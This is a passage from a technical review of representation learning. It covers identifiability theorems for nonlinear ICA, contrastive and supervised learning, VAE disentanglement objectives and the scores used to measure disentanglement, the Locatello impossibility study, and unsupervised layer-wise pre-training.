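The segment number is an example of an auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity that affects the distributions of the sources. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) also lists time stamps, class labels and an index of the environment in which the data arose. The distributions of the sources must change sufficiently with the auxiliary variable u, and the sources must be independent given u, but not necessarily overall. For example, two lamps that are both brighter in the evening are dependent across the day but may be independent at any given hour.

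*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) describes one general method, which trains a classifier to distinguish true pairs of x and u from mismatched ones. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of information in the iVAE, a variational autoencoder whose assumed source distribution depends on u. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and rebuild data. According to *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), such results typically guarantee that each source can be recovered up to order and an invertible transformation of that source alone. Brightness might be recovered as its logarithm, for example, but not mixed with another source. That paper also proves identifiability without an auxiliary variable, under additional conditions.

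Contrastive learning gets its extra information from pairs. For images, a program usually makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. Training then brings the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of different photographs apart. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) proved that this can recover the underlying factors up to a linear map. According to Reizinger and colleagues, the proof assumes that the factors are points spread uniformly over a sphere, and that the factors of one copy follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around those of the other. This distribution is roughly a Gaussian confined to the sphere, with equal spread in every direction.

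The coordinates of a point on the unit sphere are not independent, because their squares must add up to one. The theorem therefore relies on what the two copies share and does not assume that the factors are independent.

Real training differs from this model in two ways. Photographs probably form clusters instead of covering the sphere evenly, and practitioners usually discard the last few layers after training, although the theorem concerns the final output. Reizinger and colleagues report that recovery in simulations commonly gets worse as the number of factors grows.

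### Class labels

Reizinger and colleagues extended this work to ordinary supervised learning. They assume that each class c has a vector v_c on the unit sphere, and that the factors z of its images follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around v_c with the same concentration κ for every class. A continuous function maps the factors to pixels, and no two values of z produce the same image. The differences between class vectors must span the whole d-dimensional factor space, which requires at least d + 1 classes.

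Under these assumptions, a network that minimises cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, recovers z up to a linear map. The reason is again a ratio of densities. For two equally common classes a and b, the log-odds are

κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

This expression is linear in the factors. The network's log-odds are linear in its last hidden layer, so if they match this expression for enough pairs of classes, the hidden layer must be a linear function of z. The same reasoning has led to related results for language models, which are trained to classify the next token.

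In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear function of the learned features explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. The figure fell to 97.2% with ten factors and 82.1% with twenty. It was 65.5% when the examples clustered five times as tightly around their class vectors. Violating the assumption about the distribution mattered with a Laplace distribution (85.4%) but hardly at all with a Gaussian (99.6%).

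Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in artificial images, then used a linear function of the hidden layer to predict other factors. On Shapes 3D, predicted object size had a correlation of 0.99 with true size when the predictions came from a convolutional network, and 0.21 when they came from raw pixels. On real photographs of similar scenes, the correlations for the object's two position coordinates were 0.83 and 0.71.

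The theorem does not fully explain these correlations. dSprites has three shapes, and the differences between three class vectors span at most two dimensions, yet the networks retained size, horizontal position and vertical position. Convolutional networks may preserve such information whatever their task, and the comparison with raw pixels cannot rule this out. Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks in their tests on ImageNet photographs. Linear classifiers applied to the trained networks predicted most of the human-annotated properties better than chance, but some properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, were also predictable from untrained networks or from the pixels.

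### What a linear map leaves undone

Recovery up to a linear map means that the hidden layer is h = Az, where z is the vector of factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. This is enough for transfer to a new task that depends linearly on the factors, because a new output layer trained on labels can undo A. But every hidden unit may respond to every factor, so inspecting the units one at a time would reveal little.

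Linear ICA can undo A without labels if the factors meet Comon's conditions, but the contrastive and supervised theorems do not guarantee those conditions. For example, factors spread uniformly over a sphere have the same distribution along every set of perpendicular axes, like the circular Gaussian cloud, so ICA cannot identify the original axes.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) suggest in *From superposition to sparse codes* that identifiability theory explains why networks represent features linearly, and that sparse coding can then separate the features. To check linearity, they compared a vision network's representations of three images: an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the first two representations approximated the third. Across ten further examples, they report a statistically significant effect in the network's representations but not in the pixels.

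Unlike standard linear ICA, sparse coding can recover more features than a layer has dimensions, which is the situation in superposition. If at most K of N features are active at once, compressed sensing theory gives the required number of dimensions as roughly

M > K log(N/K),

up to a constant factor. With a million features and 100 active at a time, the right-hand side is about 920. The theory assumes that we know the direction of each feature. Sparse coding has to learn the directions too, so it alternates between finding a few active features that reproduce each activation vector and adjusting the directions to improve the fit.

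Finding the best sparse code for every input takes a lot of computation, so sparse autoencoders replace the search with a single linear step followed by a simple non-linear function. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such an encoder cannot achieve the best possible recovery, and report that more complex encoders do better.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that no single theorem in their account covers both steps of the combined argument. The supervised theorem assumes as many hidden dimensions as factors, and factors that are usually all non-zero, whereas sparse coding out of superposition assumes fewer dimensions than factors, and factors that are mostly zero. Exact addition would also lose information about which properties belong together, because "a blue triangle and a red square" would have the same representation as "a blue square and a red triangle".

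The right finishing method depends on whether the factors are sparse and whether they are independent. Sparse coding can pick the wrong axes when the factors are not sparse, as with the ±1 sources, and ICA is not guaranteed to find the right ones when the factors are dependent.

### Range instead of independence

Some networks may learn meaningful axes without a separate finishing step. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied when each unit comes to depend on only one source, which they call modularity. Their theory covers linear autoencoders that receive the sources, reproduce them perfectly, and have no negative activations. Among these, they look for the network with the smallest sum of squared activations and squared weights.

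If two uncorrelated sources each have mean zero and a minimum of −1, a unit that computes s₁ + s₂ needs a constant added to stay non-negative. If both sources can be −1 together, that constant is 2 and adds 2² = 4 to the mean squared activation. Separate units need constants of 1 each, which add only 1² + 1² = 2, so their total is lower. But if the sources are never very low together and their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1.2, which adds 1.44, and mixing gives the lower total.

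For two centred sources, with signs chosen so that each minimum is no further from zero than the maximum, the exact condition for modularity is that

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂E[s₁s₂] > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. Only the extreme values and the covariance enter. A simpler sufficient condition is that every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, however rarely. Independent sources meet it, but so do many dependent ones.

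In one linear test, removing a single data point changed the best representation from modular to mixed, as the theory predicted. Across many generated datasets, the condition predicted modularity, but a measure of statistical dependence did not.

Dorrell and colleagues then trained non-linear networks to report two properties of an image with one lit pixel: which region contained the pixel, and where in the region it was. They removed combinations of extreme values from some training sets, and correlated the properties in others while keeping every combination. For the same amount of statistical dependence, removing extreme combinations made the units mix the two properties much more than correlation alone did. An autoencoder for realistic artificial images showed the same pattern. Without the constraints on activations and weights, the units in the pixel task did not become modular even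 when the properties were independent.

The theory has the strange implication that one very rare example could decide how a large network organises its units, because it requires perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable points. The theory also starts from the sources themselves, and a version for linearly mixed sources remains future work. It therefore helps to explain which axes a network will use once the factors are available, but not how a network extracts them from pixels.

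### Learning many tasks at once

A set of tasks can also supply the missing information. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) reports experiments on synthetic data in which training one shared network on several tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved a more precise result in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. Their network receives a series of noisy observations of D hidden factors, passed through a fixed non-linear transformation. For each of several tasks, it estimates the probability that the factors lie on one side of a boundary, which is a straight line when D is 2.

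Each probability shows how far the network's best estimate of the factors is from a task's boundary. At 50%, the estimate is on the boundary, and at 84% it is about one standard error beyond it. With D boundaries in sufficiently different directions, these distances fix the position of the estimate, much as distances from two walls fix a position in a room. The network must therefore represent all D factors. The theorem requires correct probabilities, some noise, and at least D tasks whose boundaries span the factor space. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1, which gives the side of the boundary but not the distance.

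Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks with two factors and froze their weights. They fitted a linear decoder for the factors on three quadrants of the factor space and tested it on the fourth. The median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the decoder was fitted on all four. With more factors, performance was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors. It improved once there were at least as many tasks as factors, and transformers then performed almost perfectly. The results also held when the factors were correlated.

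The supervision in these experiments is highly informative, because the experimenters defined every task by a straight boundary in the true factor space. This supervision still does not single out the original axes, because straight boundaries remain straight under any invertible linear map. With many random boundaries, the theorem predicts that the factors will lie along perpendicular directions, and Vafidis and colleagues call such a representation disentangled. But in both the recurrent networks and the transformers, individual units responded to mixtures of the two factors.

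## Autoencoders trained to disentangle, and how disentanglement is scored

Independence alone cannot identify factors that have been mixed non-linearly, but networks trained to make their features independent have often separated size, colour and position in artificial images. Most of these networks are variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). Their success depends partly on a detail of the encoder that researchers probably chose for convenience.

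### The variational autoencoder

The encoder of an ordinary autoencoder turns an image x into a single code vector z. A VAE's encoder instead outputs a probability distribution over codes, q(z|x), usually a Gaussian with a separate mean μⱼ and variance σⱼ² for each coordinate j. The decoder rebuilds the image from a code sampled from this distribution. The model also includes a fixed distribution over codes, the prior p(z), which is usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates.

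For each image, training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expected value of log p(x|z) is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For these Gaussians it equals

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to this sum, but it is pure noise. If a coordinate instead has mean 1 and variance 0.01 for an image, it can give the decoder precise information about that image, and it adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training therefore keeps information in the code only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset what it adds to the sum.

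In 2017, Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL divergence by a number β greater than 1. Single coordinates of its codes often followed single factors, but it was not obvious why a heavier penalty would cause this.

### What the penalty contains

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, looked for the reason by averaging the KL divergence over the dataset and splitting it. If q(z) is the distribution of codes over all images together, the average equals

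I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The mutual information I(x; z) is how much information the code carries about the image. The middle term is the total correlation of the code. The final sum, the per-coordinate KL, measures how far each coordinate's own distribution is from the prior.

For two jointly Gaussian coordinates with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This is about 0.51 nats when ρ = 0.8 and 1.96 nats when ρ = 0.99. The formula does not hold in general for other distributions. In the first section's example, x and x² have zero correlation but a total correlation of 0.64 nats.

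The β-VAE raises the weight on all three terms, including the mutual information, so a high β removes information that the decoder needs. Two groups independently proposed raising only the weight on total correlation. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, called their version FactorVAE, and Chen and colleagues called theirs β-TCVAE. The table gives the weight of each penalty.

| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Per-coordinate KL |
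|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have equivalent objectives, but they estimate total correlation differently. For FactorVAE, Kim and Mnih train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones. They shuffle the codes by permuting the values of each coordinate separately across a batch of images, which removes the dependence between coordinates without changing their individual distributions. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a code is real, the average of ln(D/(1 − D)) over real codes estimates the total correlation. When the discriminator cannot distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, D is ½ and the estimate is zero. As in Schmidhuber's predictability minimisation, one network learns to detect dependence while another learns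 to remove it.

The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training. Chen and colleagues avoid a second network by estimating q(z) from each batch of images with a weighted formula, but the resulting estimate is also biased.

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with β-VAE on dSprites, a set of 737,280 black-and-white images of simple shapes, training each setting ten times with different random seeds. At about the same reconstruction error, the best average disentanglement score was 0.82 for FactorVAE and 0.73 for β-VAE. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty on mutual information made no significant difference, which suggests that the weight on total correlation matters most.

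These comparisons are good evidence that penalising dependence can help when the true factors are independent, as they are in dSprites. But Kim and Mnih warn that low total correlation is not sufficient for disentanglement. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the total correlation is zero and the code contains no information about the image.

Researchers still use these objectives. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies the β-TCVAE to simulated fluid flows, and *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) trains baselines with the same three-part penalty. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2025 method that generalises the total correlation penalty to a partial correlation penalty.

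### How the scores work

Higgins and colleagues also proposed a score. The experimenter picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that share a size but differ at random in everything else. For each coordinate, the experimenter averages the absolute difference between the two codes over many pairs. A linear classifier learns to predict the shared factor from these averages. In a perfectly disentangled code, the coordinate for the shared factor has a difference of zero.

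Kim and Mnih found that this score can reach 100% even when the code omits a factor. If the code shows a nonzero difference for every other factor, the classifier can infer that the shared factor is the missing one. They trained a β-VAE that ignored orientation, and it still scored 100% on a test that left out shape. For their own score, they take groups of images that share one factor and find the coordinate of the code that varies least within each group, relative to its usual spread. They then assign each coordinate to a factor by majority vote, and the score is the accuracy of these assignments.

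The mutual information gap (MIG), from Chen and colleagues, needs no classifier. The experimenter estimates the mutual information between every coordinate and every factor. For each factor vₖ, the second-highest value is subtracted from the highest, and the result is divided by the factor's entropy H(vₖ). The score is the average over the K factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

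where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two coordinates most informative about vₖ. If one coordinate carries 0.9 bits about a one-bit factor and the next carries 0.1, the gap for that factor is 0.8. If both carry 0.5 bits, the gap is zero.

The DCI score of Eastwood and Williams (2018) has separate parts for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which *DCI-ES* (2022) defines and extends. The experimenter trains a predictor for each factor using the whole code, then records how important each coordinate was to each predictor. For coordinate i, the importances are rescaled to add up to 1, giving shares Pᵢⱼ, and the coordinate's disentanglement is

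Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K factors. The overall score averages these, giving more weight to coordinates with greater total importance. Completeness applies the same idea to each factor, measuring whether one coordinate is enough to predict it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions, so it also depends on how powerful the predictors are.

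We can compare the scores on the coloured shapes from the first section, where red and blue squares and circles are equally common. For the DCI values, we assume that when a predictor needs two coordinates, both have equal importance.

| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total correlation | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | Red square or blue circle, versus the rest | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
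| Four values, one for each kind of object | Constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three codes identify the object completely and have independent coordinates, so a penalty on total correlation cannot distinguish them. MIG also gives a perfect score to the code with four values, because each factor has one dominant coordinate, even though both factors share that coordinate.

Each score also has awkward cases. If two coordinates are exact copies, the gap for the factor they encode is zero. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some factors end up in more than one coordinate, and proposes a correlation-based score that allows for this. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that DCI penalises a coordinate that follows one factor well and reflects all the others weakly, and constructs such a code that scores only 0.6. According to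 *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026), Do and Tran examined the theory behind the standard scores and found that each measures a different aspect of a representation.

MIG and DCI both require the true value of each factor for a sample of images, MIG to estimate mutual information and DCI to train its predictors. The scores of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih further require that the experimenter can generate images with a chosen factor held fixed. Nobody has a complete list of factors for ordinary photographs. Researchers can instead change one coordinate at a time and look at the decoded images, but Kim and Mnih consider this too subjective and laborious for comparing algorithms reliably.

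### A test with more than 12,000 models

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) combines an impossibility theorem with a large experiment. The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible functions mix such factors so that every output depends on every factor almost everywhere, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. The rotation via Gaussian variables in the previous section is one example.

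The original and mixed factors could produce exactly the same images, so a method given only the images cannot determine which set is true. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that suit the data, not that it must fail in practice.

The experiment used six kinds of VAE: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE and AnnealedVAE. DIP-VAE penalises covariance between coordinates, and AnnealedVAE gradually increases how much information the code may carry. Each method ran at six regularisation strengths (values of β, γ or the equivalent), with 50 random seeds per strength, on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All models had the same convolutional architecture and ten code coordinates. The datasets included dSprites, three harder variants of it and the artificial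 scenes of Shapes3D.

After training, researchers usually discard the encoder's noise and use the mean μ as the representation, but the independence penalties mostly did not make the components of μ more independent. As regularisation strength increased, the total correlation of the codes sampled during training generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that directly penalises covariance between the means.

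Noise can produce this difference. Suppose, with made-up figures, that two means each have variance 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, and that the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.8 to each. The correlation between the sampled coordinates is then 0.18. If everything is Gaussian, the total correlation is 0.83 nats for the means and 0.02 for the samples. Locatello and colleagues also estimated total correlation by fitting Gaussians, so they would have missed dependence like that between x and x². However, average mutual information between pairs of coordinates showed largely the same pattern.

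The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. The objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the random seed. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good one. FactorVAE's advantage in Kim and Mnih's results may be real on dSprites, but no method was consistently best across the seven datasets. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six regularisation strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

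A user without labels therefore needs some other way to choose a good model, but reconstruction error, the KL divergence and the estimated total correlation had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transfer. They chose the setting with the best score in one case and compared it with a randomly selected model in another. The chosen setting did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, 59.3% when the dataset changed, and 54.9% when both the dataset and the score changed. Choosing at random would give about 50%. A user who finds a setting that transfers well still needs a way to identify which seeds gave good runs.

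Five of the six disentanglement scores were correlated with one another, though how strongly depended on the dataset. The exception was modularity, which measures whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor. The study also found no reliable sign that disentanglement reduces the number of labels needed for a later task, a question covered in the section on generalisation.

### Why the axes line up at all

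The theorem makes the successful runs puzzling. If we rotate a VAE's code and let the decoder undo the rotation, the reconstruction stays the same. The KL divergence also stays the same, because the standard Gaussian prior is rotationally symmetric. Nothing in this ideal objective therefore makes a coordinate follow a single factor.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, attributed the alignment to the encoder's noise. The usual encoder sets a separate variance for each coordinate but no covariances, so it can add more noise along one axis than another but cannot produce the same pattern of noise at an angle to the axes.

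In their example, a decoder turns the code (a, b) into three pixel values, (4a + b, −3a + b, 5a − b). Noise in the code adds 50σₐ² + 3σ_b² to the expected squared error, so noise in a increases the error far more than the same amount of noise in b. The KL divergence penalises low variances through their logarithms. We can represent this penalty by fixing the product σₐσ_b at c. The smallest possible added error is then 2√(50 × 3) c, or about 24.5c, with most of the noise in b.

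If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the error from noise becomes 30.5σₐ² + 22.5σ_b², and its minimum rises to 52.4c. Both coordinates now affect the image about equally, so the encoder can no longer put most of the noise in a coordinate that has little effect. The error is lowest when the coordinates have perpendicular effects on the image, as they do in PCA. Rolínek and colleagues proved that a simplified form of the VAE objective favours perpendicular effects around each data point, even when the decoder is non-linear.

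They tested the explanation by letting the β-VAE's encoder produce covariances. On dSprites, the average disentanglement score, a variant of MIG, fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an ordinary autoencoder. On a synthetic dataset with two factors and a linear mapping, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71. The altered model still had a prior with independent coordinates, so this is strong evidence that the prior alone does not align the axes.

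The mechanism selects directions by their effect on the image, so it finds the true factors only if their effects happen to align with the directions of greatest local variance. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) slightly altered every image in dSprites and Shapes3D to change those directions while preserving all the factors. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, but a non-linear ICA method that relies on the order of observations in time performed as well as before.

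### A few labels, or pairs of images

A small number of labels can be enough to choose a model. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models on four datasets. On dSprites, MIG and DCI calculated on only 100 labelled images, about 0.01% of the dataset, ranked models much as most of the scores did when calculated on 10,000 test images.

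The rankings remained useful with imprecise labels, whether each factor had at most five recorded values or each label had a 10% chance of being random. They became less reliable when the labels covered only two factors, but still agreed well with the test scores. Using the 100 labels in training worked better than using them only to select a model. The impossibility theorem does not apply here, because the labels identify the factors the experimenter has in mind.

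Pairs of images can supply this information without any labels. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) considered pairs that share some factors and differ in the others, as two nearby frames of a video do. They proved that knowing how many factors changed is enough to separate the factors, even without knowing which ones changed. The theorem requires independent, continuous factors with identical distributions, a smooth invertible mapping to images and unlimited data. It also requires enough variety in which factors change, because colour and shape, for example, could not be separated if they always changed together.

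Their algorithm, Ada-GVAE, also estimates how many factors changed. For each pair, it measures the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions in every coordinate. It sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, and averages the two distributions in every coordinate whose divergence is below it. For example, if the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.55, so only the third coordinate can differ between the two images. The rest of the training follows the β-VAE. In a study of more than 15,000 models on five datasets, one of them with real images of a robot arm, Locatello and colleagues found that such pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably.

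*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) develops a theory of what different kinds of weak supervision can guarantee. The theory covers matched pairs, labels for only some factors, and image pairs labeled by which image has more of a factor.

### When the factors are correlated

The standard datasets contain every combination of factors equally often, but real data rarely do. For instance, tall people usually have longer feet, though a tall person can have short feet. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with 4,260 models in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*.

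They first proved that a VAE whose prior has independent coordinates cannot both match the data distribution perfectly and disentangle dependent factors. With separate coordinates for height and foot length, such a model would generate too many tall people with short feet.

A penalty on total correlation makes this worse. If two standard Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8, a code that reproduces them separately has a total correlation of 0.51 nats, as calculated above. A code made of their sum and difference has a total correlation of zero, because the sum and difference are independent. With γ = 35, the value in Kim and Mnih's best FactorVAE on dSprites, the penalty would be about 18 nats for the disentangled code and zero for the mixed one.

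Träuble and colleagues trained the same six kinds of VAE on datasets that each had one correlated pair of factors. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, the models typically learned one coordinate along which both increased together and another for the smaller deviations from that trend. The researchers also scored pairs of factors, with a higher score meaning the two were harder to separate in the code. The score for size and angle was 0.38 under the strongest correlation, 0.13 under the weakest and 0.08 with none. The median for uncorrelated pairs was about 0.09 throughout.

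The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets. For orientation and horizontal position in dSprites, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.17, and for two joints of a robot arm it rose from 0.16 to 0.20. Standard disentanglement scores computed over all factors did not reveal the problem, because the other factors could still be well separated.

The mixed coordinates were still of some use outside the training data. A model that Träuble and colleagues examined closely could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training. The codes for these objects extended the grid formed by the training examples, although the grid was tilted relative to the coordinate axes.

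Because the information was still there, a small correction could often recover the factors. With 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues identified the two mixed coordinates and replaced them with linear predictions of size and angle. This lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it to 0.15. The correction can fail when a factor has no natural order, such as object type, or when more than two coordinates are mixed.

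Training on pairs with Ada-GVAE worked better still. Each pair differed in exactly one factor, and the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data, so the training set contained no unusual combinations. The models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. Such pairs are hard to obtain, though, because one factor has to change while the others stay fixed. A moving robot arm might provide them naturally, but Träuble and colleagues note that changing only one factor may be impossible for attributes such as a person's sex or race.

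## Unsupervised layer-by-layer training before the labels

Researchers usually train a VAE for its code and then score the code by itself. The older proposal has a second stage, in which the network starts from the features it learned without labels and then uses labels to learn a task. From about 2006, this two-stage method was a leading way to train networks with many layers. The experiments are fairly good evidence that an unsupervised stage can help, but much weaker evidence about whether independent features help, because hardly any of them used an objective that required independence.

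### The procedure

The standard method, greedy layer-wise pre-training, trains a network one layer at a time. The experimenter trains the first hidden layer on the raw inputs without labels, using an objective such as reconstructing those inputs. The experimenter then freezes this layer, passes every input through it and trains the second layer on the results. The third layer learns from the output of the second, and so on. Finally, the experimenter adds an output layer, unfreezes all the weights and trains the whole network on labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning. The method is greedy because it optimizes each layer for its own objective without accounting for the layers above.

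Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, explain why deep networks may be hard to train without this preparation. The lower layers have to learn the features that the upper layers need while the upper layers are still learning to use them, and at the start neither does anything useful. An unsupervised objective lets the lower layers learn before the upper layers exist.

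The experiments used two kinds of layer, neither of which is designed to produce a factorial code. A denoising autoencoder receives an input with some of its values corrupted, for example set to zero, and learns to rebuild the original. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probability model that connects a layer of on-off hidden units to the inputs. An RBM's hidden units are independent of one another for any one input, but they can be strongly dependent across inputs, for example if ten of them tend to switch on for the same images.

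### Reconstruction ICA on ten million video frames

ICA can also supply the objective for a layer, but its standard form has an awkward limit. After whitening, the directions must stay perpendicular, so there can be no more features than inputs. Reconstruction ICA drops this constraint and penalises reconstruction error instead. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used a version that minimises, summed over the training images x,

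‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²).

Here W₁ᵀx is the vector of features, and W₂ rebuilds the image from them. Hⱼ sums the squares of the features in group j, and each group is called a pool. ε is a small constant, and λ, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, weights the second term.

The first term does the work of the old constraint. If the data are white and W₁ and W₂ are the same matrix W, the average of this term is the sum of the squared entries of WWᵀ − I. With as many features as inputs, this is zero only if W is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, as in ordinary ICA. With more features than inputs it can still be zero, although the features can't then all be perpendicular. (Le and colleagues let the two matrices differ, which made it easier to spread the work over many machines.)

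The second term is smaller for images that activate few pools. Ignoring ε, two features with values 3 and 4 add 5 to the sum if they share a pool and 7 if they don't. Training therefore tends to put features that are active together into the same pool. The objective allows dependence within a pool and promotes independence between pools only indirectly, through sparseness.

Le and colleagues stacked three stages of filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation, for a total of nine layers and a billion weights. They trained the network on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, which took 1,000 machines three days. The three stages trained together on the sum of their objectives, so the procedure was not strictly greedy.

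One unit came to respond to faces, although the network was trained without labels. Le and colleagues searched for the unit and threshold that best separated 13,026 faces from 23,974 other images. The best unit was 81.7% accurate. Always answering "no face" would be 64.8% accurate, and the best unit in the same network with random weights reached 67.0%. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training set, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%. They chose the unit using the same images they tested it on, which probably raised its measured accuracy a little, but the random network had the same advantage.

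To test the network with labels, they pre-trained it on video frames and ImageNet photographs, added a classifier, and fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives the accuracy on two versions of ImageNet.

| | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Their network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Their network, pre-trained | 19.2% | 15.8% |

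With 22,000 categories, the pre-trained network beat the best earlier result by 6.5 percentage points, a relative improvement of 70%. Training on labels alone accounted for 4.3 of those points, and pre-training added the other 2.2. The ImageNet test did not include a network pre-trained with a different objective for comparison. On the face test, ordinary autoencoders reached 72.3% at best and a clustering method reached 72.5%, but the autoencoders used sigmoid units and the clustering method received smaller images. We can attribute a moderate gain in accuracy to pre-training, but we cannot tell how much of it, if any, came from independence.

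### A regulariser, an aid to optimisation, or both

Erhan and colleagues asked how pre-training helps. It might act as a regulariser, which limits how freely a network can fit its training data so that it does better on new data. It might help optimisation by starting the search for good weights at a point from which it can reach a lower training error. Or it might only leave the weights at a more convenient size.

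They used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, to test whether pre-training helps only by giving the weights suitable sizes. After pre-training a network, they recorded the distribution of weights in each layer. They then drew new weights at random from those distributions, which kept the sizes but destroyed the pattern, and trained the network on the labels starting from the new weights. The table gives the average error on new digits.

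| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random weights with the pre-trained distribution | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

The size of the weights therefore explains little of the benefit. The benefit also depended on depth. Across 400 random starts, the error of pre-trained networks fell steadily from one to four hidden layers, while the error of networks without pre-training rose after two. The researchers could not train five layers effectively without pre-training.

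Several results are consistent with pre-training acting as a regulariser. At the same training loss, pre-trained networks had a lower test loss, and with two or three layers they could end with a higher training loss. Pre-training helped networks with large layers but hurt those with small layers. Erhan and colleagues suggest that a small layer uses its capacity on the main variations in the images, few of which may matter for the labels. Standard penalties on the size of the weights helped far less than pre-training.

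However, a regulariser should matter less as data become plentiful. The researchers generated ten million digits by distorting the originals, and the advantage of pre-training still persisted to the end. A pre-trained network with one hidden layer also had a lower error on the training examples themselves, as expected if pre-training aids optimisation. These runs used only one random start per model, so their results are less reliable than those on ordinary MNIST.

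Erhan and colleagues explain both sets of results by where training starts. As the weights of a network with sigmoid units grow, the network becomes more non-linear and it becomes harder for training to move the weights out of their current region. Whatever comes first, whether pre-training or the earliest labelled examples, therefore has a lasting influence. To check this, they replaced one million of the ten million digits at a time and measured how much the trained network's outputs changed. Early examples mattered more than most later ones, although the very last also mattered because the learning rate was constant. Pre-trained networks were less sensitive to the replacement.

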